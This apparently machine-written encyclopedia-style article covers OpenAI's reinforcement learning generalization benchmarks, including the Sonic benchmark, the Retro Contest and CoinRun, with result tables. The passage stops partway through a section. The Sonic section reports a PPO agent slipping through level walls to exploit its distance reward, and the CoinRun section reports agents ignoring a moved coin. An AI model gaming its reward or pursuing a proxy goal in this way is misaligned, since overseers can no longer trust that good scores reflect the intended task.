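# Poor generalization in OpenAI's reinforcement learning benchmarks: Sonic, CoinRun and Procgen

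## The plan for one agent that could play any game, and how such agents were tested

Between April 2018 and December 2019 OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later made ChatGPT, published three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods) built from video games: the Sonic benchmark, CoinRun and Procgen. All three test reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to act by trial, error and reward. They measure how well an agent plays levels (playable layouts of a game) that it did not see in training. For the Sonic benchmark, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, divided the levels of existing *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into a training set and a test set. CoinRun, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and Procgen, from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), use procedural generation,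 in which an algorithm builds each level from a random number called a seed, so the supply of levels is almost unlimited. Agents tended to learn the particulars of their training levels, and often needed to train on thousands of levels before they played new ones about as well as those they had trained on.

That was awkward for OpenAI, which in 2016 had set out to build one agent that could play almost anything.

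### OpenAI's goals in 2016

In June 2016, half a year after its founding, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals, signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The list included a household robot and an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language. The fourth goal was to solve a wide variety of games with a single agent. It depended on the first goal, a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves what its user wants across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. OpenAI planned to use a common format for what the agent sees and does in all these environments, so that the same agent could run in each. OpenAI argued that games are so diverse that learning to play them quickly and well would require significant advances in reinforcement learning and in generative models, which learn to produce data resembling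 what they were trained on.

Universe followed in December. It was a software platform that let an agent practice on a thousand existing programs, including Flash games, Atari games and small browser tasks. The agent saw the screen's pixels and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), gave the goal as a single agent that could use its past experience in Universe to quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments, "which would be a major step towards general intelligence." From here on, "generalist RL agent" means an agent trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks and meant to use that experience on unfamiliar ones.

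OpenAI also offered an explanation for why nobody had built such an agent. It described existing systems as "Narrow AI". AlphaGo, for example, had beaten the world champion at Go but could do nothing sensible outside the game. Agents did not carry their experience from one task to the next. Researchers started each agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials, until it learned to repeat whatever had happened to earn a reward. OpenAI proposed training an agent on a wide enough range of tasks, which should lead it to develop knowledge of the world and ways of solving problems that it could reuse.

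This was a hypothesis, and the first Universe results did not test it. After an hour of training, one agent scored +17 out of 21 at a sped-up version of the tennis game Pong, where human players scored -11. Others learned racing games. OpenAI reported no case in which practice at one game helped an agent with another, but promised a benchmark for this "in upcoming weeks." The Sonic benchmark came out sixteen months later, on a new library of games called Gym Retro. A notice on the code of OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* now directs visitors to Gym Retro.

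### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a number, and a new observation. The agent is never told which action would have been best. Each pass through this loop is a timestep, and researchers count an agent's experience in timesteps. An episode is one attempt, from the reset to the end of the game or a time limit. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) prepared Atari games for reinforcement learning. In these games, the observation is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, the action is one of 18 settings of the joystick and its button, and the reward is typically the change in the player's score.

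The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each situation, a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect. Most methods count distant rewards for somewhat less than near ones, so the quantity to maximize from timestep $t$ onward is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $R$ is a reward and the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network takes in the pixels and puts out either the policy itself or the estimates from which the policy follows. The benchmarks mostly used two algorithms, one of each sort.

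Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it at OpenAI, which soon made it the company's default, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) records. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates for each action whether it turned out better or worse than expected (its "advantage," $\hat{A}_t$), makes the better actions likelier and the worse ones less likely, and after several passes over the same data throws the data away and collects more. A large change on the strength of one batch can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $r_t$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*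 (2024) sets it out, the algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right).$$

Nichol and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 in their Sonic experiments, so once training on a batch had made a good action 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further no longer improved PPO's objective.

Rainbow instead learns to predict reward. It is a version of the deep Q-network, or DQN, whose neural network estimates how much discounted reward will follow each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience in a replay memory, which holds the last million timesteps in the original design, and trains on random samples from that memory. Training moves each sampled action's old estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the highest estimate for the next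 situation. The agent uses each experience many times, whereas PPO soon discards it. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six known improvements to DQN. One replays more often the moments from which the network still has most to learn, and another counts several steps of real reward before using an estimate. The combination set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games.

### Training levels, test levels and the gap between them

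Researchers test image-recognition programs on photographs the programs haven't seen, because a program that had only memorized its training examples would otherwise get a perfect score. Overfitting means learning the details of the training material instead of a skill that works on new material. A game-playing agent could overfit by learning to jump whenever a certain cloud appears, which works only on the level with that cloud.

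The remedy is the same as for photographs: train the agent on one set of levels and score it on another. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy $\pi$ in a way that comes down to

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

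where $R$ is the average total reward per episode. An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on the test levels has a gap of 3.

A small gap does not always mean that an agent generalizes well. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero because it plays equally badly on training and test levels. The gap can also vanish because the test levels happen to be easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a method first by its test score and use the gap as a supplement.

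Whether the agent may keep learning during the test also matters. Zero-shot performance is the score on new levels with no further learning on them. Fine-tuning means training the agent further on the new level. Nichol and colleagues measured both after joint training, in which one agent learns on all the training levels at once. Zero-shot performance depends only on what the agent has already learned, while a score after fine-tuning also depends on how fast it learns. A fine-tuning test needs a strict limit on timesteps to be informative, because with unlimited practice an agent might do just as well without the earlier training.

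In the Universe announcement, OpenAI said it wanted an agent that could "quickly master" unfamiliar environments. That allows for some practice, so a poor zero-shot score does not by itself refute the plan. An agent would still achieve part of OpenAI's goal if it started badly on a new level but improved far faster than a beginner.

### Why Atari scores could not reveal overfitting

For most of the 2010s, the standard test was the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games from Bellemare and colleagues. They knew that testing on the training data inflates results, and they set aside five games for training and fifty for testing, which seemed to provide the necessary split.

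The researchers carried over only the algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate, from the five games to the fifty. On each of the fifty games they trained a new agent for 5,000 episodes, then scored it over 500 more episodes of the same game with learning switched off. This guards against methods that their designers have tuned to a handful of games. One such method, a technique for detecting objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games and much worse on the rest. The procedure does not guard against an agent that memorizes the game it is trained on. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that later researchers did not keep even to this split, with some tuning their settings on the whole suite and others tuning them separately for each game.

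"A single agent" could mean two different things. Hessel and colleagues called Rainbow "a *single* agent setup" because it used the same settings for all 57 games, but they trained a separate network from scratch for each one. OpenAI wanted one trained agent that could play all the games. Atari scores were good evidence that one learning algorithm could cope with many games without help specific to any of them. That was a real achievement, and it was what the test was for, but the scores didn't show what a trained agent could do anywhere else. Kirk and colleagues note that if the training and test environments are identical, the generalization gap is always zero, however much the agent has memorized. Nichol and colleagues complained that research in the field tended to "train on the test set."

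An agent could do well on Atari games by memorizing actions, because in the original test each game always began in the same state and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried, replays the best one so far and occasionally tries a random change. It has no skill that could carry over to a different situation. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 1,432 points at Space Invaders against 673 for DQN, and 6,909 at Asterix against 3,501. It lost to DQN on the other three games in that comparison. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

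Their fix, called "sticky actions", was to add a 25 percent chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute fell to 148 points at Space Invaders and 308 at Asterix. DQN hardly changed, with 687 and 3,123, so it was doing more than replaying a fixed sequence. But sticky actions change the timing of play but not the game itself. Hessel and colleagues also left the game unchanged when they started some test episodes from positions taken from human games, to see how far an agent depended on its own usual path. Neither check used levels held back from training, so an agent could pass both even if it could play only the layouts it had practiced on.

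### A new level, a new game, a new kind of task

"Unfamiliar" can mean several things, and the evidence differs a good deal between them. The smallest change is a new level of the same game, where the layout is different but the rules, controls, aim and most of the objects stay the same. OpenAI's three benchmarks test this kind of change. Procgen has sixteen games, but the standard test trains and scores an agent on one of them at a time.

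A new game differs more from what an agent has trained on than a new level does, because the rules and the aim change as well. By 2018 several groups had found that networks trained on some Atari games then learned others faster. The networks still had to practice each new game, and Nichol and colleagues judged the reduction in practice time to be fairly small in most of this work. They suspected that Atari games are too different from one another for large gains, and they chose Sonic partly because it has many similar levels. Sonic, the first of the three benchmarks, was therefore deliberately easier than the task Universe had been meant for.

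The most distant form of generalization is to a new kind of task, such as going from a platform game to booking a flight on a website, one of the browser tasks OpenAI was preparing for Universe. Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be algorithms that learn from experience across many domains and apply it to a new problem. He named robotics and language processing as areas where they could be used.

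If an agent has played a game for millions of timesteps and cannot handle a new layout of it, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the rules change too. Success on new layouts is less informative, since an agent may play every possible level of one game well and still fail at another. An agent may also fail because it had too little variety to learn from. DeepMind (2021), Google's AI laboratory, named a shortage of training tasks as a major cause of agents' inability to adapt to new games. OpenAI's 2016 plan to train agents on a wide range of tasks rested on much the same assumption, but the Universe announcement did not estimate how wide a range would be enough.

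## The Sonic benchmark and the Retro Contest

On April 5, 2018, OpenAI opened a two-month public contest to build agents for unfamiliar levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. It also released a benchmark that researchers could run themselves. In Sonic, the player steers a fast-running hedgehog from the left end of a level to the right, past enemies, spikes and moving platforms. In *Gym Retro* (2018), OpenAI called generalization between levels of one game the "easier problem."

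The Sonic benchmark tested on a small scale what OpenAI had hoped to achieve with Universe. Developers could train an agent for as long as they liked on one set of levels, and the benchmark then measured how quickly the agent learned to play new ones well.

### Gym Retro

The benchmark uses Gym Retro, software that runs old console games in emulators, which are programs that imitate the original hardware, and gives agents the same interface to each game. *Retro Contest* (2018), the post that launched the contest, described Gym Retro as OpenAI's second attempt at a large collection of games, after Universe. OpenAI had not been able to get good results from Universe, which it attributed to engineering problems. Universe's games ran only in real time, without waiting for the agent to act. The software also had to work out what was happening in a game from the picture on the screen, and it was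 often unreliable.

Gym Retro reads the console's memory instead. Nichol and colleagues explain that each game comes with a file listing where in memory to find quantities such as the score. A second file uses those quantities to define the reward and the end of an episode. Saved snapshots of the console let an agent restart from the beginning of any chosen level.

The first release of OpenAI's *Gym Retro* covered 30 Sega games and 62 Atari games, and by the end of May 2018 the collection had passed 1,000. OpenAI has since stopped maintaining it. The code repository has been read-only since May 29, 2026, and users must supply almost all of the games themselves.

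### Levels, rewards and the limit on practice

The benchmark has 58 levels from three games: *Sonic The Hedgehog*, *Sonic The Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*. Each game is divided into zones, most of which have two or three acts. The acts of a zone tend to share scenery and objects but have different layouts. Nichol and colleagues chose 11 test levels by randomly picking zones with more than one act and holding back one act from each, which left 47 levels for training. An agent tested on Act 1 of the Hydrocity Zone, for example, could already have practiced on Act 2. The test levels therefore differed from the training levels mainly in layout, with few new objects or textures.

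The agent receives the screen as a color image and chooses a combination of buttons. There are 12 buttons, but only eight combinations matter much in Sonic. The agent chooses every four frames, or about 15 times a second, and each choice counts as one timestep. Each new action has a 25% chance of taking effect one frame late. Nichol and colleagues called this "sticky frame skip." It serves the same purpose as the sticky actions in Atari tests.

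An episode ends when Sonic reaches the end of the level, loses a life or has played for 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes. The reward is mostly for distance. An agent collects 9,000 points in total for getting from the start of a level to its end, whatever the level's length, and loses points for moving left. It also gets a speed bonus for finishing the level, which starts at 1,000 points and falls steadily to zero at the time limit. A perfect score is therefore between 9,000 and 10,000. Nichol and colleagues left out the boss fights that close many levels because they differ too much from the rest of the game.

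Rewarding distance gives an agent something to learn from almost at once, but it can also mislead the agent. In Act 2 of the Labyrinth Zone, the route forward includes a long stretch to the left. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to complete this detour and recover the lost reward. Nichol and colleagues reduced the problem for their own agents by rewarding them only for getting further right than before in the same episode, so they lost no reward by turning back. The agents still had no hint of when to turn back. Agents could also exploit the reward. OpenAI showed one PPO agent that had learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right.

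An agent plays each test level for one million timesteps, or about 18 hours of game time, and may learn throughout, but it may not carry anything over from one test level to another. Its score on a level is the average over all episodes, including the early ones, so the score depends on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it eventually plays. Nichol and colleagues chose one million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

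### How five algorithms and four people scored

Nichol and colleagues tested PPO and Rainbow, each from scratch and after joint training on the 47 training levels, and a simple script called JERK. They also recruited four people. The second column of scores shows how well the algorithms played at the end of the million timesteps.

| Player | Practice on the training levels | Average score on the 11 test levels | Score at the end |
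|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Joint Rainbow | joint training | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Joint PPO | joint training | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Four people | two hours | 7,438 | not given |

Since distance accounts for 9,000 points, joint PPO's score of 3,128 means that its average attempt covered about a third of a level. The human players scored more than twice as much, with only one hour on each test level compared with 18 hours for the algorithms. Part of their advantage came from prior knowledge rather than faster learning, because a person who has never played Sonic already has a good idea of what spikes and springs do. But OpenAI had hoped that training an agent on many tasks would give it this kind of general knowledge, which helps in unfamiliar settings.

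### JERK, a script that ignores the screen

JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge) has no neural network and does not use the screen image. It records only which buttons it pressed and how much reward followed.

To explore, JERK runs right for 100 timesteps, a little under seven seconds, jumping occasionally. If it gets no reward in that time, it runs left for 70 timesteps, also with jumps, and then runs right again. When the episode ends, JERK saves the sequence of button presses up to the point where the total reward was highest. In other episodes it replays the best sequence it has saved. The chance of a replay starts at 25 percent and rises over the million timesteps, reaching 100 percent for the last quarter. Because the sticky frame skip can make the same presses produce different rewards, JERK keeps a running average of the reward from each sequence.

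JERK beat PPO from scratch by 28 percent overall, and on seven of the 11 levels. On three levels (Hydrocity Act 1, Metropolis Act 3 and Star Light Act 3), it also beat both versions of Rainbow and joint PPO. Nichol and colleagues attributed its success to its perfect memory and an exploration strategy that suits Sonic. JERK is related to the Brute, the program that had exposed the weakness of Atari scores by memorizing actions, and it still worked despite the random delays. A score of about 2,000 on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that an agent can interpret what is on the screen.

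### What joint training added

For joint training, Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the training environment in parallel, four for each training level. At each learning step, PPO averaged the updates from all the copies, so a single network learned every level evenly. The researchers then used this network as the starting point on each test level and kept everything else the same as for PPO from scratch.

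Joint training slightly more than doubled PPO's score, from 1,489 to 3,128. The score rose on 10 of the 11 test levels and fell on one, Star Light Act 3, from 2,134 to 1,445. OpenAI found the result exciting because it showed that transfer from the training levels could have "a large and reliable effect."

"Large" is fair for PPO, but "reliable" is harder to defend because joint training did little for Rainbow. It raised Rainbow's average by 8 percent, with overlapping margins of error, and did not change its final performance. One likely reason is that Rainbow had not learned the training levels very well, so it had less to transfer. At the end of joint training it averaged 3,152 on those levels, against 5,084 for PPO. Nichol and colleagues were surprised that Rainbow did not keep its lead over PPO after joint training. They also tried a version of Reptile, a method that searches for a starting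 network that is quick to fine-tune, and got worse results than with plain joint training.

For a generalist agent, the most important comparison is between the best experienced agent and the best beginner. Joint PPO beat Rainbow trained from scratch by about 14 percent. More than half of that lead came from a single level, Green Hill Act 2. On the other ten levels the difference was about 7 percent, and Rainbow scored higher on five of them. Joint training had taken hundreds of millions of timesteps, or thousands of hours of Sonic, yet it gave only a modest advantage over an agent that had never seen the game but used a better learning algorithm. Nichol and colleagues wrote that their best transfer results were "not much better" than their best results from scratch.

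During joint training, the agent's zero-shot performance rose in the first few million timesteps and then barely changed. Scores after fine-tuning improved until about 50 million timesteps. After that, the agent kept improving on the training levels but not on the test levels, which the researchers interpreted as the start of overfitting.

The two curves suggest that joint training mostly made the network quicker to train on a new level, and only slightly better at playing one without practice. The network must have learned something useful for new levels between five million and 50 million timesteps, because fine-tuning went better, but not enough to play a level before practicing on it. After 50 million timesteps, the benefit to fine-tuning stopped growing too.

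### Green Hill and Hydrocity

The results were uneven across the 11 levels, which the average does not show. Joint PPO outscored the human players on one test level and scored far below them on another.

| Player | Green Hill Act 2 | Hydrocity Act 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,478 | 623 |
| JERK | 3,702 | 2,613 |
| Rainbow | 6,332 | 886 |
| Joint Rainbow | 6,107 | 865 |
| Joint PPO | 8,769 | 1,250 |
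| Four people | 8,166 | 7,146 |

Green Hill Act 2 was the only level where any algorithm averaged a higher score than the human players. Joint training had prepared PPO well for it, because the training set contained the zone's other two acts, and joint PPO averaged 7,116 on Act 1 and 9,879 on Act 3. The level also seems to suit a player who mostly runs right and jumps, since Rainbow from scratch and JERK both had their best scores there.

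On Hydrocity Act 1, all the learning agents did badly. Rainbow's score at the end of its 18 hours was 867.2 in every run, and so was joint Rainbow's. The agents had evidently stopped at the same spot, less than a tenth of the way through the level, and joint training had not helped them past it. The zone does contain obstacles that a player can't pass just by running, such as a door that opens when the player jumps on a button, but it isn't clear from the scores alone which one stopped Rainbow. JERK's blind mixture of running, jumping and backing up got much further. Joint PPO eventually made some progress and was scoring 2,822 by the end.

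Overfitting only partly explains such failures. After joint training, PPO scored more than 9,000 on nine of its 47 training levels but less than 3,000 on sixteen, according to Nichol and colleagues. On Labyrinth Act 2, the level with the long detour, it scored 1,338. On Hydrocity Act 2, the training level most like Hydrocity Act 1, its two training runs ended thousands of points apart. The agent could not have carried over a skill that it never learned. On levels like these, the problem was exploration, because the agent had to find a way past an obstacle when running right no longer earned any reward.

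### The contest

The Retro Contest invited outsiders to work on the same problem. Contestants could train their agents on any games or data they liked, and OpenAI then ran each agent for a million timesteps on levels it had made for the contest. OpenAI reported in a second *Retro Contest* post (2018) that 923 teams registered and 229 submitted at least one agent. It ran 4,448 evaluations, about 20 for each team that submitted an agent.

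During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked agents on five levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor and described as low-quality. After each submission, teams saw their score and a video of their agent on one of these levels, so they could gradually fit their agents to the leaderboard. To counter this, OpenAI planned to base the final ranking on new levels, and ran the latest submission from each of the top ten teams three times on 11 levels made by skilled designers. The order changed only a little, which suggests that the leading teams had not fitted their agents very closely to the leaderboard.

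| Entry | Score on the 11 final levels |
|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 |
| mistake | 4,446 |
| aborg | 4,430 |
| whatever | 4,274 |
| Students of Plato | 4,269 |
| OpenAI's joint PPO | 4,070 |
| OpenAI's joint Rainbow | 3,843 |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,498 |

These scores cannot be compared with those in the benchmark paper because the levels are different. OpenAI's joint PPO baseline scored 3,128 on the paper's test levels and 4,070 on the contest's, so the winner's 4,692 was a 15 percent improvement over the baseline. The paper's human average of 7,438 also cannot be used to measure how close the winner came to human play.

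Dharmaraja, a team of six from the Chinese company Alibaba and Nanjing University, won with a variant of joint PPO. They gave the network color images instead of grayscale ones, added some button combinations, and paid the agent a bonus for reaching screens it had not seen before. Alibaba Cloud's *How We Won OpenAI's Retro Contest*, a condensed republication of the team's account, reports that a later model averaged about 7,300 on the training levels, compared with about 5,500 for the one they submitted. They held the later model back because they were not confident it would generalize.

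Two graduate students in Beijing, competing as the team mistake, took second place without pretraining. They started from OpenAI's Rainbow baseline, added a layer to the network, and changed how many steps of real reward Rainbow counts before relying on an estimate and how often it updates the copy of the network that supplies those estimates. Their agent began each level far behind the pretrained agents but caught up as it practiced, even though its runs hit a 12-hour time limit before they had finished. It beat OpenAI's joint PPO by 9 percent. The team had also tried joint training, but it lowered their scores. Alexandre Borghi, competing alone as aborg, took third place, 16 points behind mistake. He used joint PPO with extra training levels from the Sonic games for two other consoles.

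Pretraining was not necessarily useless, since both the winner and Borghi relied on it. Each team also changed several things at once, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of any one change. But a well-tuned agent without pretraining came second, which suggests that experience with other Sonic levels was not a decisive advantage. OpenAI was surprised by the strong performance of tuned versions of its own baselines and concluded that settings matter a great deal in reinforcement learning.

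OpenAI also took the results as evidence that nobody could win with tricks specific to Sonic, since the best entries were general learning methods. One contestant's experience makes that look less certain, because a short script of rules for running and jumping did well. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018) reports that JERK, submitted unchanged, scored higher on the leaderboard levels than plain PPO or Rainbow, although PPO got only one run. On the one level that contestants could watch, this original version spent the rest of its episode bouncing back and forth at a spring. The contestant then revised the script by hand more than a dozen times. The most effective changes were longer series of jumps and a rule to keep running right when a replayed sequence ran out, where the original script stood still. The best single run reached 4,371, but that score overstates how well the script did,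 because it is the highest of many runs on levels the contestant was tuning against.

The short deadline hurt less conventional methods. *World Models applied to Sonic* (2018) describes how Dylan Djian, a software student in Paris who won one of the prizes for best write-up, trained one network to compress the screen into a short list of numbers and another to predict what would happen next. A small controller used both to choose which buttons to press. Djian had time for about 80 rounds of improvement to the controller, while the method's inventors had used more than 1,000 on a simple racing game.

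OpenAI hoped that "off-beat" approaches like this would do better in a second round, which it planned to hold "in a few months." There is no sign that this round took place. The next generalization contest that OpenAI is known to have helped organize was a competition on the Procgen benchmark, announced in 2020, with 16 public games and four secret ones.

### Few levels, long practice and memorization

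The Sonic benchmark had few levels because people had to design each one. Its 47 training levels may have been too few for an agent to learn to play Sonic in general, but nobody could test this by designing a few thousand more. In their paper on CoinRun, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's researchers concluded that agents need far more training levels than earlier work on transfer had used. They used procedural generation to create those levels.

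Eleven test levels are also too few to measure the generalization gap reliably. Joint PPO averaged 5,084 on its training levels and 3,926 on the test levels at the end of fine-tuning, which looks like overfitting. But Joint Rainbow scored lower on the training levels (3,152) than on the test levels (3,704). Levels differ so much in difficulty that a few easy or hard ones can create or hide a gap, and fine-tuning makes the comparison even less clear.

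Eighteen hours is a long time to fine-tune on a level that a person can play well within an hour. It gives an untrained agent time to catch up, as Rainbow did, and any agent time to memorize the layout. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that mastering a Sonic level "involves some degree of memorization," and that algorithms that memorize quickly might do poorly on other tasks. JERK showed how far memorization could go, since all it learned about a test level was which buttons to press and when.

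## CoinRun and the number of levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI released their own platform game, CoinRun, in December 2018 to find out how many levels an agent needs. Its generator can produce billions of levels. The researchers trained agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, then tested them on levels they had never seen. With the small network that was then standard, the generalization gap stayed large until the agent had several thousand training levels, while a deeper network needed about a quarter as many.

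### How the game works

In a CoinRun level, the agent's character starts at the far left and a single coin is at the far right, with pits, fixed obstacles and moving enemies in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The coin is the only source of reward. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper that used the game, set the reward at 10 points and counted seven distinct actions.

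The Sonic benchmark rewards distance, but CoinRun rewards an agent only for reaching the coin. An agent's score can therefore be read directly as the percentage of levels it solves.

Each seed always gives the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ seeds, or about 4.3 billion. The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It also picks the level's appearance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) counted 34 backgrounds, six kinds of ground, five characters and nine moving obstacles in *Network Randomization*. Every large set of levels contains some very easy ones, and Cobbe and colleagues found that this mixture helped their agents learn.

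The agent sees a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, centered on its character. A single image does not show how fast the character is moving, which an agent must know to time a jump. The researchers therefore painted two small squares in the corner of the image that show horizontal and vertical speed. Agents could instead work out the speed from several recent images or from a memory built into the network, but agents that did this generalized less well.

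CoinRun's simplicity makes its results easier to interpret than Sonic's. In Sonic, a low score on a new level could mean that the agent had overfitted or that it had never learned the necessary skill. The researchers made CoinRun easy enough that existing algorithms could learn to play all levels almost perfectly, given enough training levels and practice. If an agent solves its training levels but fails on new ones, overfitting is the likely explanation. The researchers could also change the number of training levels while keeping everything else the same.

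For simplicity, CoinRun always places the coin at the far right of the level, which unintentionally means the score can't distinguish an agent that looks for coins from one that runs to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when other researchers moved the coin, agents typically ignored it.

### Nine agents and two networks

For the main experiment in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million timesteps each. Eight had fixed training sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode. The researchers then scored each agent zero-shot and averaged each result over 10,000 episodes. They ran the whole experiment five times with newly generated training sets.

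They used two image networks throughout. Nature-CNN, the usual choice for Atari agents since 2015, has three convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters that respond to particular patterns. IMPALA-CNN, from 2018, is deeper. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 15-layer network with residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input to its output and make a deep network easier to train.

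The choice of test levels changed between versions of the paper. The researchers first tested agents only on levels of the highest difficulty, and the evaluation script that Cobbe and colleagues published still does so. A gap measured that way overstates overfitting because it is partly due to harder levels. The July 2019 version of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes training and test levels that come from the same distribution. Some of that version's scores follow, in percent of levels solved. Each gap is calculated from the unrounded scores.

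| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
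| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | -0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had practiced on but only two thirds of the new ones. An agent can finish some levels by luck, so even two thirds is less impressive than it sounds. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that random actions averaged 3.28 points on the easy version of CoinRun that OpenAI later included in Procgen. A coin is worth 10 points, so random actions solved about a third of the levels. The figure for the original game may differ, but it is unlikely to be near zero.

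Test scores rose steadily with the number of training levels, while Nature-CNN's training score fell from 99.5 percent with 100 levels to about 90 percent with thousands. Even with an unlimited supply of training levels, Nature-CNN solved only 90 percent of new levels, so its remaining errors had little to do with overfitting. It had not learned to play the game better than that in 256 million timesteps.

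### How often an agent replays a level

The agent with the unlimited supply played about 2 million levels, each of them once. The other agents had the same amount of practice, so a rough estimate of how often they saw each level is

$$\text{replays per level} \approx \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{\text{number of training levels}}.$$

The agent replays each level about 20,000 times when it trains on 100 levels, 4,000 times with 500 levels, 500 times with 4,000 levels and 125 times with 16,000 levels. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, put the range at "thousands to millions of times," but its own figures give a range of 125 to 20,000.

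The total amount of practice was fixed, so agents trained on more levels also repeated each level less, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Part of the improvement at 16,000 levels could come from the agent having fewer chances to memorize each one. Some evidence suggests that repetition does harm by itself. In a longer run on 500 levels, the researchers noticed overfitting begin at around 200 million timesteps, by which point the agent had played each level several thousand times, but they estimated that stopping earlier would have improved the test score only slightly. Either way, for a fixed amount of computing time, training on new levels helps more than repeating old ones.

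### What happened at 16,000 levels

The best-known result from CoinRun is that agents overfit even with 16,000 training levels, which OpenAI's announcement emphasized with an exclamation mark. In the final paper's scores, however, this overfitting appears mainly in the smaller network and is modest even there.

Nature-CNN's gap between training and test scores was 1.7 points at 16,000 levels. With unlimited levels the gap was 0.8 points, but that agent had no fixed set of levels to overfit to, so a gap of this size can arise by chance. Nature-CNN's test score rose from 87.6 percent at 16,000 levels to 90.0 percent with no limit. IMPALA-CNN's gap was already below two points at 4,000 levels. At 16,000 levels it was 0.3 points, smaller than the variation in its test score between repeats.

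It is still fair to say that an agent needs "thousands of levels" to generalize in CoinRun, even though the player only has to run right and jump over obstacles. IMPALA-CNN had a generalization gap of 12.9 points with 1,000 training levels and 6.9 points with 2,000. The Sonic benchmark had only 47 training levels, less than half the smallest set in this experiment, and Sonic is the harder game. If an agent needs as many levels in Sonic as in CoinRun, the Sonic training set was too small by a factor of about 85.

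These results were discouraging for OpenAI's plan to build a generalist RL agent, because such an agent might need thousands of variations of each game as well as many different games. But PPO with IMPALA-CNN solved 98.3 percent of new levels when it had an unlimited supply of training levels, so a standard algorithm could learn a skill that worked on unfamiliar layouts if its training levels were varied enough. That supports OpenAI's 2016 assumption that agents failed to generalize because their training was too narrow, at least for new levels of a single simple game.

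### Why the deeper network did better

IMPALA-CNN generalized much better than Nature-CNN from a limited number of levels. With 2,000 training levels, it solved 90.9 percent of new ones, slightly more than Nature-CNN solved with unlimited training levels. With 500 levels, it outscored Nature-CNN trained on 4,000.

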